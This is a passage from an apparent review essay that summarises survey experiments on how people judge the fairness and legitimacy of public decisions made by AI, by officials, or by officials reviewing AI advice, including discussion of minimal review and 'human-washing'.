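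The table probably understates the difference, because it includes only people who had already called the decision unfair, and far more people did so when AI was responsible. Counting everyone who read the benefits case, about 61% of the AI group and about 33% of the officials' group thought the process unfair and said they would probably appeal. An automated system that saves a benefits agency staff time on claims could therefore lose some of that time on appeals. However, saying that one would appeal is much easier than doing it, for both groups.

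The RAND experiment compared human decisions with automated ones and did not include decisions made by a human with algorithmic advice. Treyger and colleagues acknowledge that real systems usually combine human and algorithmic work, but they chose the starker contrast to focus participants' attention. The experiment shows how much people object to automated decisions on benefits, but not how much a human reviewer would reduce that objection.

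### Complex tasks and suspected bias

Stakes and complexity are easy to confuse. A decision has high stakes if a lot depends on it, and it is complex if making it well takes judgement about the circumstances. Calculating a pension, for example, has high stakes but can be fairly mechanical.

Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, ran two survey experiments with 109 public employees in the Netherlands. They tested the hypothesis that employees' acceptance of algorithms for a management practice depends on how complex the practice is, and measured procedural justice, which is much the same as procedural fairness. Decuypere and Van de Vijver (2023), in *Survey experiment*, report that human decisions seemed fairer for tasks that need more human skill at taking context into account. The sample is small, and the employees were judging how managers might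 treat staff, so the result may not carry over to citizens dealing with an agency. It does agree with the survey by Pickering and colleagues in the United Kingdom and Japan, where people were fairly open to AI doing routine administrative work but less supportive when the decisions became complex or discretionary.

Decuypere and Van de Vijver's own experiments, presented in October 2023, are about tax audits in Belgium. Participants read that the tax administration picks 100 people to check for fraud. In one version, a tax auditor selects 80 of them and an AI system selects 20. In another, they select 50 each, and in the third, the auditor selects 20 and the AI system 80.

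In the larger of the two experiments, the 2,366 respondents rated the procedure as better at avoiding bias and more consistent when the AI system chose more people. On a seven-point scale, the rating for avoiding bias rose from 4.42 when the system chose 20 people to 4.63 when it chose 50 and 4.82 when it chose 80, a total increase of about a third of a standard deviation. The rating for consistency rose from 4.36 to 4.64, a bit less than a quarter of a standard deviation. An earlier and much smaller experiment with students and tax professionals had found a larger difference on bias, of about a full point.

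But in both experiments, people's ratings of the procedure's overall fairness did not differ significantly between the three versions, even though they rated the AI system as less biased and more consistent. The RAND data have a similar pattern, with little difference between human and machine on bias and a large one on fairness. So part of the disagreement between studies arises because some ask about bias and others about fairness, and people judge AI more favorably when asked about bias.

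The rise in ratings for avoiding bias was smaller among people who trusted the tax administration. This fits the explanation based on suspicion of officials, since people who already believe that auditors are even-handed would expect less benefit from replacing them. Respondents in the large experiment favoured, on average, an even split of the work between humans and AI, but their answers varied widely. In the small experiment, tax professionals wanted AI to do 72% of the work and students wanted it to do 55%, although Decuypere and Van de Vijver had expected the professionals to be more sceptical.

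In these experiments, the auditor and the AI system each pick their own suspects. Neither checks the other, and no version of the experiments had one of them pick everyone. The results are informative about how people want to divide work between officials and AI, but splitting the cases evenly differs from giving a human the final say over all of them. Selecting people is also only the first step of an audit, and a human auditor presumably examines the books afterwards.

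### Faster service, less control

Speed is much of what governments hope to gain from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people respond to hearing about this benefit and then about the drawbacks. They recruited 1,198 participants through Prolific, in proportions meant to match the UK population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three descriptions, about tax returns, welfare benefits and bail.

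The design draws on principal–agent theory, which is about what happens when one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whom they can't fully observe or control. Wuttke and colleagues treat citizens as the principal and the AI system as an unusual kind of agent. They identify three risks: nobody can tell how the system decides, the state can no longer do without it, and people can't effectively challenge its decisions. Participants read about human officials doing the work, AI doing it with various benefits, or AI doing it with the same benefits followed by one of the three risks.

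Describing only the benefits of AI, such as faster service, raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. It also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points, a quarter of a standard deviation. For instance, they agreed more strongly that anonymous forces beyond their control make the decisions that affect their lives.

The increase in trust is hard to attribute to AI itself. In the human version, tedious checks delay tax refunds, welfare claims take four to six weeks, and tired judges treat similar defendants differently. In the AI version, all of this improves. No participant read about human officials who were quick and consistent, and such officials might well have raised trust just as much. The greater loss of control is better evidence of an effect of AI, because it occurred even though the service improved.

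Both questions began with "In this country", and participants had just imagined their country with a reformed tax office. They were probably answering about the imagined country, so the results are not good evidence that one paragraph about AI permanently changes how much Britons trust their government.

The stakes of the decision made little visible difference. Trust rose by 0.41 points for tax, 0.67 for welfare and 0.38 for bail, and the sense of lost control rose by 0.35, 0.23 and 0.43 respectively. The margins of error are about a quarter of a point either way, so these estimates overlap heavily. Welfare may have gained the most trust because its old system sounded worst, with people in urgent need waiting weeks for money. AI also seemed to do nearly everything in the welfare case, while in the bail case it only produced a risk score for the court. Bail did no better than welfare, though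 we would expect it to if people cared most about keeping a human involved.

When participants read about any of the three risks, the gain in trust became a loss. Trust fell to about half a point below its level under human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the government to use less AI.

### What participants knew about the human's work

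If a human's presence makes a decision seem legitimate, it matters whether people are responding to the presence itself or to what they imagine the human doing. Participants in all the studies in this section read descriptions instead of watching officials work, and the descriptions vary greatly in how much detail they give about what the officials do.

| Study | What participants read about the human | What it tests |
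|---|---|---|
| Waldman and Martin | The organisation hires a professional as overseer | An assurance of presence |
| Aoki | Humans are still in the decision loop | An assurance of presence |
| Finnish child-welfare experiment | The assessment does or doesn't involve a human | Presence, with no amount of work given in the abstract |
| Decuypere and Van de Vijver | The auditor selects 20, 50 or 80 of 100 people | The human's share of the work |
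| Treyger and colleagues | Officials decide, or AI does | Replacement of the human |
| Wuttke and colleagues | Officials approve most AI decisions without proper review (in some versions) | A description of minimal review |

The studies that found a clear benefit from adding a human to an AI system are the ones that assured participants a human was involved. They support the view that an agency can raise perceived legitimacy by announcing human involvement, but they cannot show whether the benefit would last if people learned that the human rarely intervened.

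Wuttke and colleagues come closest to that situation, although they set out to study something else. To illustrate decisions that people can't challenge, they described a tax office in which a human auditor must officially sign every assessment. After staff cuts, the few remaining auditors adopt most of the AI system's decisions without reading them, and the auditor becomes "a mere rubber stamp for what the machine proposes". In the matching welfare description, a supervisor approves most decisions without meaningful review. The bail description uses a similar passage to illustrate dependency on AI, in which judges defer to the risk scores and gradually lose the ability to question them.

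| Case | Trust compared with human officials: AI with benefits | Trust compared with human officials: same, with minimal review and other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | +0.41 | −0.57 |
| Welfare | +0.67 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Bail | +0.38 | −0.57 |

In each case, the added passage lowered trust by 0.87 to 0.98 points compared with describing only the benefits of the same AI system. For tax, it raised the sense of lost control by another 1.1 points. Having a human sign the decisions did not prevent these effects once people knew how little the signature involved.

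The whole drop cannot be attributed to minimal review, however, because the tax passage also mentions layoffs, has the AI system handle the first round of objections, and makes citizens go to court before a human will look at their case. It ends by calling the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which strongly steers readers toward a negative judgement. In a pilot study with 301 other people, the descriptions of unchallengeable decisions reduced by about 0.9 points participants' agreement that they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state. Participants may have minded the blocked appeals far more than the unread files. Testing this would require an experiment that keeps staffing and appeals the same and changes only how closely the official reviews each case.

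## Experiments on political decisions made with AI advice

Political decisions set the goals that officials apply when they check a tax return or a benefit claim. When the European Union divides its budget between transport, research and the environment, there is no correct answer to compare the result with, so nobody can give an error rate as Waldman and Martin did for decisions about parole and potholes. A reviewer who catches mistakes is also less useful, because people who dislike a budget mostly disagree about what the money should be spent on.

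Citizens also expect politicians to represent them. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) argue that people often judge administrative uses of AI on performance and fairness, but in a parliament they also want a chain of responsible humans that leads back to the voters. Their surveys in the United Kingdom and Japan found more support for AI that helps members of parliament decide than for AI that decides in their place. If they are right, having a human with the final say in politics matters both as a safeguard against bad software and because voters can remove that person. Input legitimacy therefore matters much more in politics than in the experiments on agencies, where it hardly came up.

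### Dividing the EU budget

The most direct test is now fairly old. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, surveyed 572 people in Germany in April 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were unpaid volunteers from an online panel, and 59% had a university-level education, so they do not represent the German public. Each read one of three descriptions of how the EU sets its annual budget:

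- **Politicians alone:** the European Commission drafts a budget, which the member states' governments and the European Parliament debate, negotiate and, if necessary, change.
- **AI proposal, then debate:** an AI system at the European Court of Auditors calculates the "optimal" division of the money within a few hours, and the Commission, the European Council and the Parliament then debate, negotiate and, if necessary, change it.
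- **AI calculation, then signature:** the same system calculates the budget, the Court of Auditors audits it, and the President of the Commission and the budget commissioner receive it for signature.

All participants saw the same pie chart of spending. Starke and Lünich asked the usual questions about citizens' influence (input legitimacy) and the fairness of the process (throughput legitimacy). For output legitimacy, they asked separately whether the process would achieve the EU's stated goals, such as better transport links, and whether participants accepted the decision. The table gives the differences from the condition in which politicians decided alone, in points on a five-point scale.

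| Measure | AI proposal, then debate | AI calculation, then signature |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Achieving the goals | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Accepting the decision | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.35 |

Ratings of the AI-advised decision matched those of the decision politicians made alone on every measure except input legitimacy. With about 185 people per version, the study had a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest loss of perceived fairness. Starke and Lünich had expected AI to improve people's ratings of the results, but it did not. When the AI system's calculation needed only a signature, acceptance fell by about a third of a standard deviation, even though the pie chart was identical.

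The fall in input legitimacy is harder to explain. Decisions by politicians alone scored only 1.90 out of 5, so most participants already doubted that people like them had any influence, and AI advice lowered the score further. Yet in the advised version the Parliament could still debate and change the budget. The main difference was who wrote the first draft. In the human-only version, the Commission writes it, and the Commission isn't directly elected either.

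Participants may have thought that the first draft settled most of the budget, or that there was little left to debate once a computer had found the "optimal" answer. They did not learn what the system was optimising, which is most of the political question in a budget.

### Choosing sites for wind turbines

A 2022 German law requires the country to set aside 2% of its land for wind turbines by 2032. Choosing the land is contentious because people living nearby bear most of the drawbacks, while everyone gets the electricity. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 Germans about two ways to choose it. They used quotas for age, gender and education, and collected responses in July and August 2022, also before ChatGPT was released.

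In one version, an AI system proposes sites using technical and geographical data and data on how far local people accept turbines. In the other, a citizens' council selects areas. A regional authority has to approve the proposals in both versions, so the same humans make the final decision. Lünich and colleagues call the council version human decision-making, but they acknowledge that German planning doesn't normally involve such a council and that their design cannot isolate the effect of AI.

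Participants rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The differences in throughput legitimacy (0.01 points), expected results (0.01) and acceptance (0.06) were not significant. The margins of error allow a true difference of at most 0.17 points on any of these three. This study is therefore better evidence than the smaller EU study that people see the arrangements as about equal.

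The gap in input legitimacy is smaller than one might expect, given that citizens sit on the council while the AI system only has data about them. One reason may be that the questions were about whether all citizens, or "people like me", could take part, and most people will never sit on a citizens' council.

Lünich and colleagues also tested whether an emergency makes AI advice more acceptable. Half of the participants read a quotation from Robert Habeck, then economics minister, describing energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. A threat to national security could favour the AI system by making people care more about quick results and less about procedure, or count against it by making them want somebody who is clearly responsible.

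The quotation did not significantly change any of the ratings or the gaps between AI and council. However, the estimate for the gap in input legitimacy has a margin of error of about ±0.22 points, nearly as large as the gap itself. Most participants who did not see the quotation probably had the energy crisis in mind anyway. Russia had invaded Ukraine only five months earlier, and this group rated the role of the security threat in the decision at about 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among those who saw the quotation.

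### Who seemed to be deciding

Starke and Lünich asked participants how automated the process was and how large a role politicians played, again on five-point scales, to check whether they had noticed the differences between the three EU procedures. The answers also indicate well who participants thought was really deciding.

| Version | How automated | Role of politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians alone | 2.11 | 4.45 |
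| AI proposal, then debate | 4.16 | 3.41 |
| AI calculation, then signature | 4.52 | 2.63 |

When politicians received AI advice but kept the final say and could rewrite the whole proposal, participants still considered the decision almost as automated as the one that needed only a signature. They also thought that politicians played a much smaller role than when politicians acted alone.

Ratings of input legitimacy fell by about a quarter of a point for each point that the politicians' role shrank. Three averages are weak evidence of a pattern, but it would explain why the version with AI advice scored lower only on input legitimacy. People may have felt less represented without finding the process less fair.

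The signature version is the most relevant to minimal review. Starke and Lünich call it independent decision-making by an algorithm, but humans audit the calculation and two senior politicians are given it to sign. Participants weren't told whether the politicians could refuse. If they could, this is an advised decision with minimal review, and its ratings suggest that participants considered a signature a poor substitute for a debate. Wuttke and colleagues got a similar result with auditors who sign tax assessments without reading them.

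But the signature version also leaves out the Parliament and the national governments, so people may have objected to the absence of their elected representatives rather than to the lack of closer scrutiny. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the Parliament approve the AI system's budget without a debate.

The description of the advised version, by contrast, is too vague, because "if necessary, adapted" doesn't specify how much governments change the proposal. One participant may imagine them negotiating every line, as they usually do, and another may imagine them approving it unchanged. Starke and Lünich suggest that the advised decision did well because politicians can modify or overrule the system. That is plausible, but they did not vary how often politicians do so.

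Many participants in the wind-power study seem to have noticed little difference between the two procedures. They rated the role of technology at about 3.6 out of 5 when an AI system proposed the sites and 3.2 when the council did. For the role of interest groups, such as politicians and residents, the ratings were about 3.6 and 3.9. The corresponding differences between the AI-advised and human-only versions of the EU budget were about two points and one point. The wind-power results for the two procedures may therefore be similar partly because some participants didn't notice how much the AI system did.

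### One adviser among several

People might want AI to have some influence on a decision, but not much. Haesevoets and colleagues (2024), in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, examined this in three studies with UK respondents recruited through Prolific. They looked at decisional weight, or how much say AI should have in public decisions compared with politicians, citizens and human experts.

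Respondents wanted AI to have much less weight than any of the three human groups, and they preferred it to advise those humans rather than decide alone. They also considered AI more suitable for less ideological decisions. They thought AI contributed less to legitimacy than the humans did and that, like human experts, it contributed more to output legitimacy than to input or throughput legitimacy.

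People seem to see AI as a kind of expert that should have less influence than a human expert. This fits the German results on input legitimacy, since an expert doesn't represent anybody, however good their draft is.

It fits less well with the finding that an AI-drafted EU budget seemed about as fair as one drafted by politicians. A system that drafts the entire budget has a lot of weight by most standards. The difference may come from the method, because people who assign weights must compare AI with humans directly, while each of Starke and Lünich's participants read about only one procedure. Participants may also have assumed that the debate would greatly reduce the system's influence.

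The two German experiments can't confirm that the effect of AI advice depends on how ideological a decision is. Dividing a budget is probably more ideological than finding sites for wind turbines once a law has set the target, yet input legitimacy was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower with AI advice in both. But the budget study compared AI advice with politicians and the wind-power study compared it with a citizens' council, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. People also disagree about which decisions are ideological. A supporter of wind power may see siting as a technical matter, while an opponent may see it as the whole dispute.

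### Elected leaders who consult AI models

The AI systems in these experiments have an official role in the procedure. When a leader asks a chatbot for a second opinion, as the Swedish prime minister has done, the decision looks human-only unless the leader mentions the chatbot. The Finnish Parliament used AI more openly in 2021, at an experimental hearing where GPT-3, an early language model, simulated expert testimony. According to Pickering and colleagues, the hearing started a debate about the symbolic authority of such a system as well as its abilities.

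Researchers do not yet seem to have published an experiment in which voters judge an elected leader's decision after learning that the leader consulted an AI model. The closest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026), which reports three preregistered studies with more than 7,600 Americans. It distinguishes between using AI to help run a campaign, to help reach voters and to deceive them. People generally disliked AI in campaigns, and Jungherr and colleagues argue that people's reactions depend on how seriously each use violates a norm.

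If this idea applies to leaders in office, people would object little to a minister who has a model summarise a long report, and more to one who asks it which policy to choose, because voters elected the minister for the minister's own judgement. The EU budget study also gives some reason to expect a loss of input legitimacy even if the leader makes the final decision. But its participants, in 2019, were picturing a program that calculates an answer from official data. People who now use a chatbot every day may find it normal for a minister to do the same, or may be warier because they know how often chatbots simply agree with the user.

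### When people dislike the decision

Political decisions have losers, and whether the losers accept them is the harder test of legitimacy. Covid-19 vaccination was a clear example. In Bavaria, a computer program ranked people for appointments by age, but it gave younger people in the priority group, such as medical staff, a random value between 80 and 100, so most of them ranked ahead of people who were actually 80.

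Lünich and Kieslich (2022) surveyed 1,602 Germans in March and April 2021, when vaccines were scarce and available only to priority groups. Participants read about a plan, drawn up by either an AI system or Germany's standing commission on vaccination, that put either teachers or prisoners first. Both groups had a high risk of infection, but participants were much happier with early vaccination for teachers (4.31 on a five-point scale) than for prisoners (2.09).

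Putting prisoners first lowered the legitimacy of the decision by 0.66 points, or more than half a standard deviation. Who had drawn up the plan hardly mattered. With trust held constant, the baseline estimates of legitimacy were 3.39 for the commission and 3.36 for the AI system. The legitimacy measure made this result somewhat more likely, because it included participants' agreement and satisfaction with the decision, which are close to liking it.

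Lünich and Kieslich found that trusting the decision-maker, whether the commission or the AI system, did not make an unwelcome plan easier to accept, contrary to their expectation. Trust in the decision-maker had no measurable relationship with perceived legitimacy. General trust in AI, however, strongly predicted whether participants saw computer systems as a good way to distribute vaccines. Apparently, people can approve of a tool in general and still reject its decisions.

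Unlike in the vaccine study, participants in the wind-power study who trusted politicians or AI more gave higher ratings on all the measures. This may be because the decision was about how to choose sites, not how to rank popular and unpopular groups. As in the vaccine study, participants' ratings were related to their own preferences. Those who were one standard deviation more favourable to wind power rated acceptance of the decision 0.63 standard deviations higher and throughput legitimacy 0.41 higher, after adjustment for trust and other characteristics. These are correlations, but they are far larger than any effect of replacing the citizens' council with an AI system.

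The vaccine study didn't include a decision made on advice, so it can't show whether a minister's approval would have made the prisoners' priority easier to accept. The commission's real job is to recommend priorities, so both versions featured something like an adviser and nobody who made the final decision.

AI could also help people accept decisions they disagree with, even when it doesn't propose anything. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of a policy issue. An interactive display then shows these experiences alongside predictions of who would support the policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 participants all faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using the display increased perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's views. Other citizens seem to have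 made the difference, rather than an official with a veto. But the sample is small, and hearing people's experiences might have helped just as much if a human had done the interviews.

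## Experiments that vary how closely the human reviews the AI's advice

Most of the experiments so far did not tell participants how much work the human does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did, and in 2026 they and three co-authors published a larger study that describes how much work a judge does. In both studies, people on average rated decisions with very little human review about as fair as decisions by a human alone. The studies differ on whether closer review makes a decision seem fairer, which matters to an agency deciding how much staff time to spend on review.

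### Four ways to order a search

In the policing setting, one of three in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, the police want to prevent violent assaults by searching everyone in a small area of the city for weapons. A senior officer collects information on past assaults to work out which area to search. The rest of the description depended on the arrangement. The ratings are averages over all three settings, on the seven-point scale.

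| Arrangement | What participants read | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Close review | An algorithm analyses the material, but the decision will "never be based on the computer algorithm alone". The officer always does a separate in-depth analysis. | 5.20 |
| Human-only | The officer does an in-depth analysis, assesses the risk and decides. | 4.89 |
| Minimal review | The decision will "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". The officer "will sometimes conduct his or her own analysis". | 4.84 |
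| Automated | The algorithm orders the searches, and the officer "cannot override the decision". | 4.64 |

Participants rated close review significantly fairer than each of the other three conditions. They rated it 0.31 points above the human-only decision, a larger difference than the human–AI fairness gap of 0.25. Human control alone can't explain the higher rating, since the officer who works without software has at least as much control.

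Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that the officer under minimal review has handed over the decision in practice but not formally. Some participants may have cared that the officer could step in, even if this rarely happened. Others may have assumed that "sometimes" meant in difficult cases, which would be a sensible way to divide the work.

### How much of the gap minimal review closes

Minimal review, in which the officer usually does no analysis, scored 0.20 points above the automated decision. That is four-fifths of the whole gap of 0.25 points, but it is an average, and the results differed greatly between the settings.

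| Setting | Human-only | Close review | Minimal review | Automated | Recovered by minimal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 | 0.16 of 0.45 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 0.23 of 0.29 |
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 | No gap to recover |

In policing, people thought an officer deciding alone was no fairer than an algorithm deciding alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this is because people lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. The low score for officers lowers the human-only average, which makes minimal review look better. Without policing, the gap between human-only and algorithm-only decisions is 0.37 points, and minimal review closes only about half of it.

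In school admissions it recovers about a third. Participants rated a board that does all the work itself 0.29 points fairer than one that mostly follows the software, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). So light human review did lower perceived fairness in one of the three settings. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that the school was the only setting in which a group made the decision, and a group may inspire more confidence than a single official. The school also judges a child's prospects, while the police assess an area. The three settings differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

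### "Not significantly different" is not "equal"

The 0.05-point difference between minimal review and the human-only decision was not significant, but a short calculation shows how large the true difference could still be.

With 400 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.55, the standard error of each group's average (its typical chance error) is 1.55 divided by the square root of 400, or about 0.078. The standard error of the difference between two groups is the square root of 2 times that, or about 0.11, because both averages have chance error. A 95% interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about ±0.21.

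That gives a range from −0.16 to 0.26 around the difference of 0.05. People might consider minimal review anywhere from 0.16 points fairer than a human alone to 0.26 points less fair, which is as large as the whole human–AI gap.

Each participant gave three ratings, which narrows the interval somewhat. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.5 with each other, the interval shrinks to about ±0.18. Three times as many people giving one rating each would shrink it further, to ±0.12, because someone who rates the first procedure generously will probably rate the next one generously too.

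The comparison with full automation is more reliable. Minimal review still scored significantly higher than the automated decision (p = 0.017) in a regression that allowed for repeated answers and adjusted for participants' characteristics. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people prefer minimal human review to none, but weak evidence that they like it as much as diligent review.

Showing that two procedures are about equal requires a different test, called an equivalence test. Researchers state in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the plausible range for the difference, usually a 90% interval, falls entirely within that limit. If the limit is 0.1 points, the true difference is zero, and each person gives one rating, they would need about 4,100 people per arrangement for an 80% chance of passing the test, roughly ten times as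 many as in this experiment.

### Credit for accuracy

After each fairness question, participants rated how accurately the decision-maker would assess the risk or the chance of success. Close review, in which a human and an algorithm both analyse every case, scored highest at 5.20 out of 7. Minimal review scored 5.01, the human alone 4.90 and the algorithm alone 4.83, and the last two did not differ significantly. The top score for close review is consistent with the second-opinion explanation.

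Hermstrüwer and Langenbach then ran a mediation analysis, which splits an arrangement's effect on perceived fairness into two parts. The indirect part arises when the arrangement changes how accurate people expect the assessment to be, which in turn changes how fair they find the procedure. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the change in perceived accuracy by the difference in perceived fairness associated with each point of perceived accuracy. The direct part is the rest of the effect.

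If, for illustration, each point of accuracy added 0.6 points of fairness, accuracy would explain more of the fairness gap for close review than for the automated decision. Close review scores 0.30 points higher than the human-only decision on accuracy, which would account for 0.18 of its 0.31-point lead on fairness. The automated decision scores 0.07 points lower than the human-only decision on accuracy, which would account for only 0.04 of the 0.25-point gap in fairness.

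The mediation analysis showed the same pattern. Expected accuracy explained a considerable part of close review's advantage over the human-only decision, but the indirect effect through accuracy was not significant for the automated decision. People seem to like close review largely because they expect it to be right more often, and to dislike automation for some other reason. That reason could be disrespect or a lack of accountability, but the experiment didn't measure either. The reason may be different when the decision-maker is a judge, since *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, linked the human advantage mainly to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness.

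The same reasoning makes the result for minimal review look less secure. Participants expected minimal review to be 0.11 points more accurate than a human alone, which would add about 0.07 points of fairness at the made-up rate of 0.6. Yet they rated it 0.05 points less fair, so something else must have lowered its rating by about 0.12 points. In the regression, minimal review was rated less fair than the human-only decision once Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for perceived accuracy, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067). People may accept an official who seldom checks the advice because they think the software is accurate. If so, a few well-publicised errors could lose the agency much of that approval.

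Close review still scored significantly higher than minimal review after the adjustment for perceived accuracy, so people probably wanted more from the officer's work than better predictions. But participants' beliefs about accuracy were not randomly assigned. Participants also answered the accuracy question just after the fairness question, and having called a procedure fair may have made them more inclined to call it accurate.

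### Judges who review briefly

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. Participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration (the private settlement of disputes) made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation and keeps final authority.

An earlier abstract of the research, for a September 2025 seminar at the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE (2025)), describes a single experiment with more than 4,800 observations. It compared five arrangements:

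- an algorithm decides, with no human oversight
- a judge decides without an algorithm after a thorough review
- a judge decides without an algorithm after a brief review
- a judge decides with an algorithm's advice after a thorough review
- a judge decides with an algorithm's advice after a brief review

This design fixes a problem with the 2023 study, in which the human working alone always did an in-depth analysis. Compared with that human-only decision, minimal review both added an algorithm and removed most of the human work. This design includes a brief human-only review, so researchers can compare two equally hurried judges, one with an algorithm and one without.

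Participants again thought an algorithm deciding alone was less fair than a human judge. The gap disappeared when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even briefly, and a more thorough review made little further difference.

How strongly the study supports the word "disappeared" depends, as before, on the margin of error. If each of the 4,800 observations came from a different person, the five arrangements had equal shares, and ratings varied as much as in 2023, the 95% interval around any difference between two arrangements would be about ±0.14 points. That is narrower than ±0.21, but the study could still miss a small loss of perceived fairness. The choice of human judge as the benchmark also matters, because a judge who barely reads the file is easier to match than a careful one, unless people don't care how carefully judges work.

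Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. Their 264 participants evaluated a legal decision after learning that it came from a human, an AI system or both together. They rated the AI judge's decision significantly lower on procedural fairness and on interactional fairness, which concerns how respectfully and openly an authority treats people. They viewed the joint decision much like the human one.

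With about 88 people per version, though, the confidence interval around a difference is roughly ±0.3 standard deviations, nearly twice the human–AI gap in the 2023 study. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate drop in perceived fairness for joint decisions. It also varied who decided, not how closely the human reviewed the advice, so it is better evidence for the value of a human's presence than for the value of brief review.

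*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an experiment in which being able to contest a decision improved perceived fairness, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

### Who the judge reassures

Chen and colleagues report that adding a human judge closed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. According to the seminar abstract, though, the gap was smaller among Black participants as a whole to begin with, meaning they objected less to an automated court.

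This is roughly what the suspicion explanation predicts. Someone who expects judges to treat Black defendants unfairly would see a judge in charge of the algorithm as a source of bias as well as care. The 2023 ratings for police officers also fit this explanation. In that study, Black participants also rated the procedures as fairer overall than other participants did, and they expected the automated ones to be more accurate (5.34 compared with 4.68).

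Instead of suspecting judges, Black liberals might distrust the algorithm so much that they think its advice will taint whatever the judge decides. An experiment could separate these two explanations by asking participants how much bias they expect from the judge and from the software. Comparing "complete" with "partial" can also mislead, because a gap that is small and hard to measure in one group can look closed or half-closed by chance.

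### Whether closer review helps

In the 2023 experiment, people rated decisions 0.36 points higher when the human reviewed the AI's advice closely than when the review was minimal. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the difference was significant in all three settings. In the 2026 experiment, how closely the judge reviewed the advice had no detectable effect on ratings. That experiment probably would have detected a difference of 0.36, since it used a similar scale and its interval was only about ±0.14.

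Close review scored higher by 0.28 points in policing, 0.43 in school admissions and 0.35 in refugee placement. For the setting to explain the result for courts, courts would have to differ from all three. They might, if people assume that a judge is competent and careful even in a hurry but don't assume this of a police officer or a case manager. But a bail decision is in some ways quite like the policing case, since both involve predicting crime.

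A more specific version of this explanation is that close review helps more when the decision rests on a prediction. In every 2023 setting, the official had to estimate a probability, and people liked close review largely because they expected it to improve the estimate. A criminal sentence depends partly on what the offender deserves, which a second calculation can't settle. If this explanation is right, closer review should help more for bail than for sentencing.

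The wording seems to me-too small a detail to matter until one compares what the human actually does.

In the 2023 study, minimal review meant that the official did no analysis in most cases, so most people got no human attention. In the 2026 study, a brief review still meant that a judge looked at the recommendation in every case. If people mainly want somebody to have considered their case, a quick look at every file could satisfy them where a careful look at a few would not. The 2023 description of close review was also unusually emphatic. It included a promise that the decision would never rest on the algorithm alone, and a second full analysis of every case.

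Differences in measurement probably explain less, because both studies asked about procedural fairness and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach worked on both. Timing is harder to rule out, because the 2023 study first circulated in 2022 and many people started using AI models between then and the later study. People who now only glance over a chatbot's answers may find it natural for a judge to do the same.

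The difference in wording is the most convincing of these explanations and would be easy to test. Researchers could describe two officials who spend the same total time on review, one spending two minutes on each of 100 files and the other 40 minutes on each of five. If people rate the first higher, they care more about how many cases get attention than about how much attention each one gets.

### The risk of human-washing

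Chen and colleagues warn that people's indifference to how closely a human reviews the advice raises the risk of human-washing. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a year, and a thorough review takes 30 minutes while a brief one takes two. Thorough reviews would take 5,000 hours of staff time a year, and brief ones about 330. If the public considers both equally fair, the agency has an incentive to choose brief reviews, because they save more than 4,600 hours a year without reducing public approval.

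Participants in these experiments knew that the review was brief, and it reassured them anyway. A law meant to counter human-washing by making courts publish how long their judges spend on each recommendation might therefore change perceptions very little. The 2023 result for schools is more encouraging about disclosure, since participants who read that the board mostly followed the software rated the procedure as less fair.

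The warning goes slightly beyond the evidence, however, because people who accept a brief review of good software aren't making a mistake. To show human-washing, researchers would have to tell participants that the algorithm often errs and that the brief review seldom catches the errors, and then find that participants still consider the procedure fair. Waldman and Martin came close when they stated error rates and found that hiring an overseer offset much of the damage, but their participants could have assumed that the overseer corrected mistakes.

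Thorough review isn't necessarily much better. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that human oversight is unlikely to protect people from harmful algorithms, even when the overseers have real discretion, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police officers, for example, have followed incorrect advice that they were free to reject. But the paper also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

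If that argument is right, people who ignore the difference between brief and thorough review are making a smaller mistake than it seems. They would be making a larger one if they found either kind of review reassuring.

### Blame for following or overriding advice

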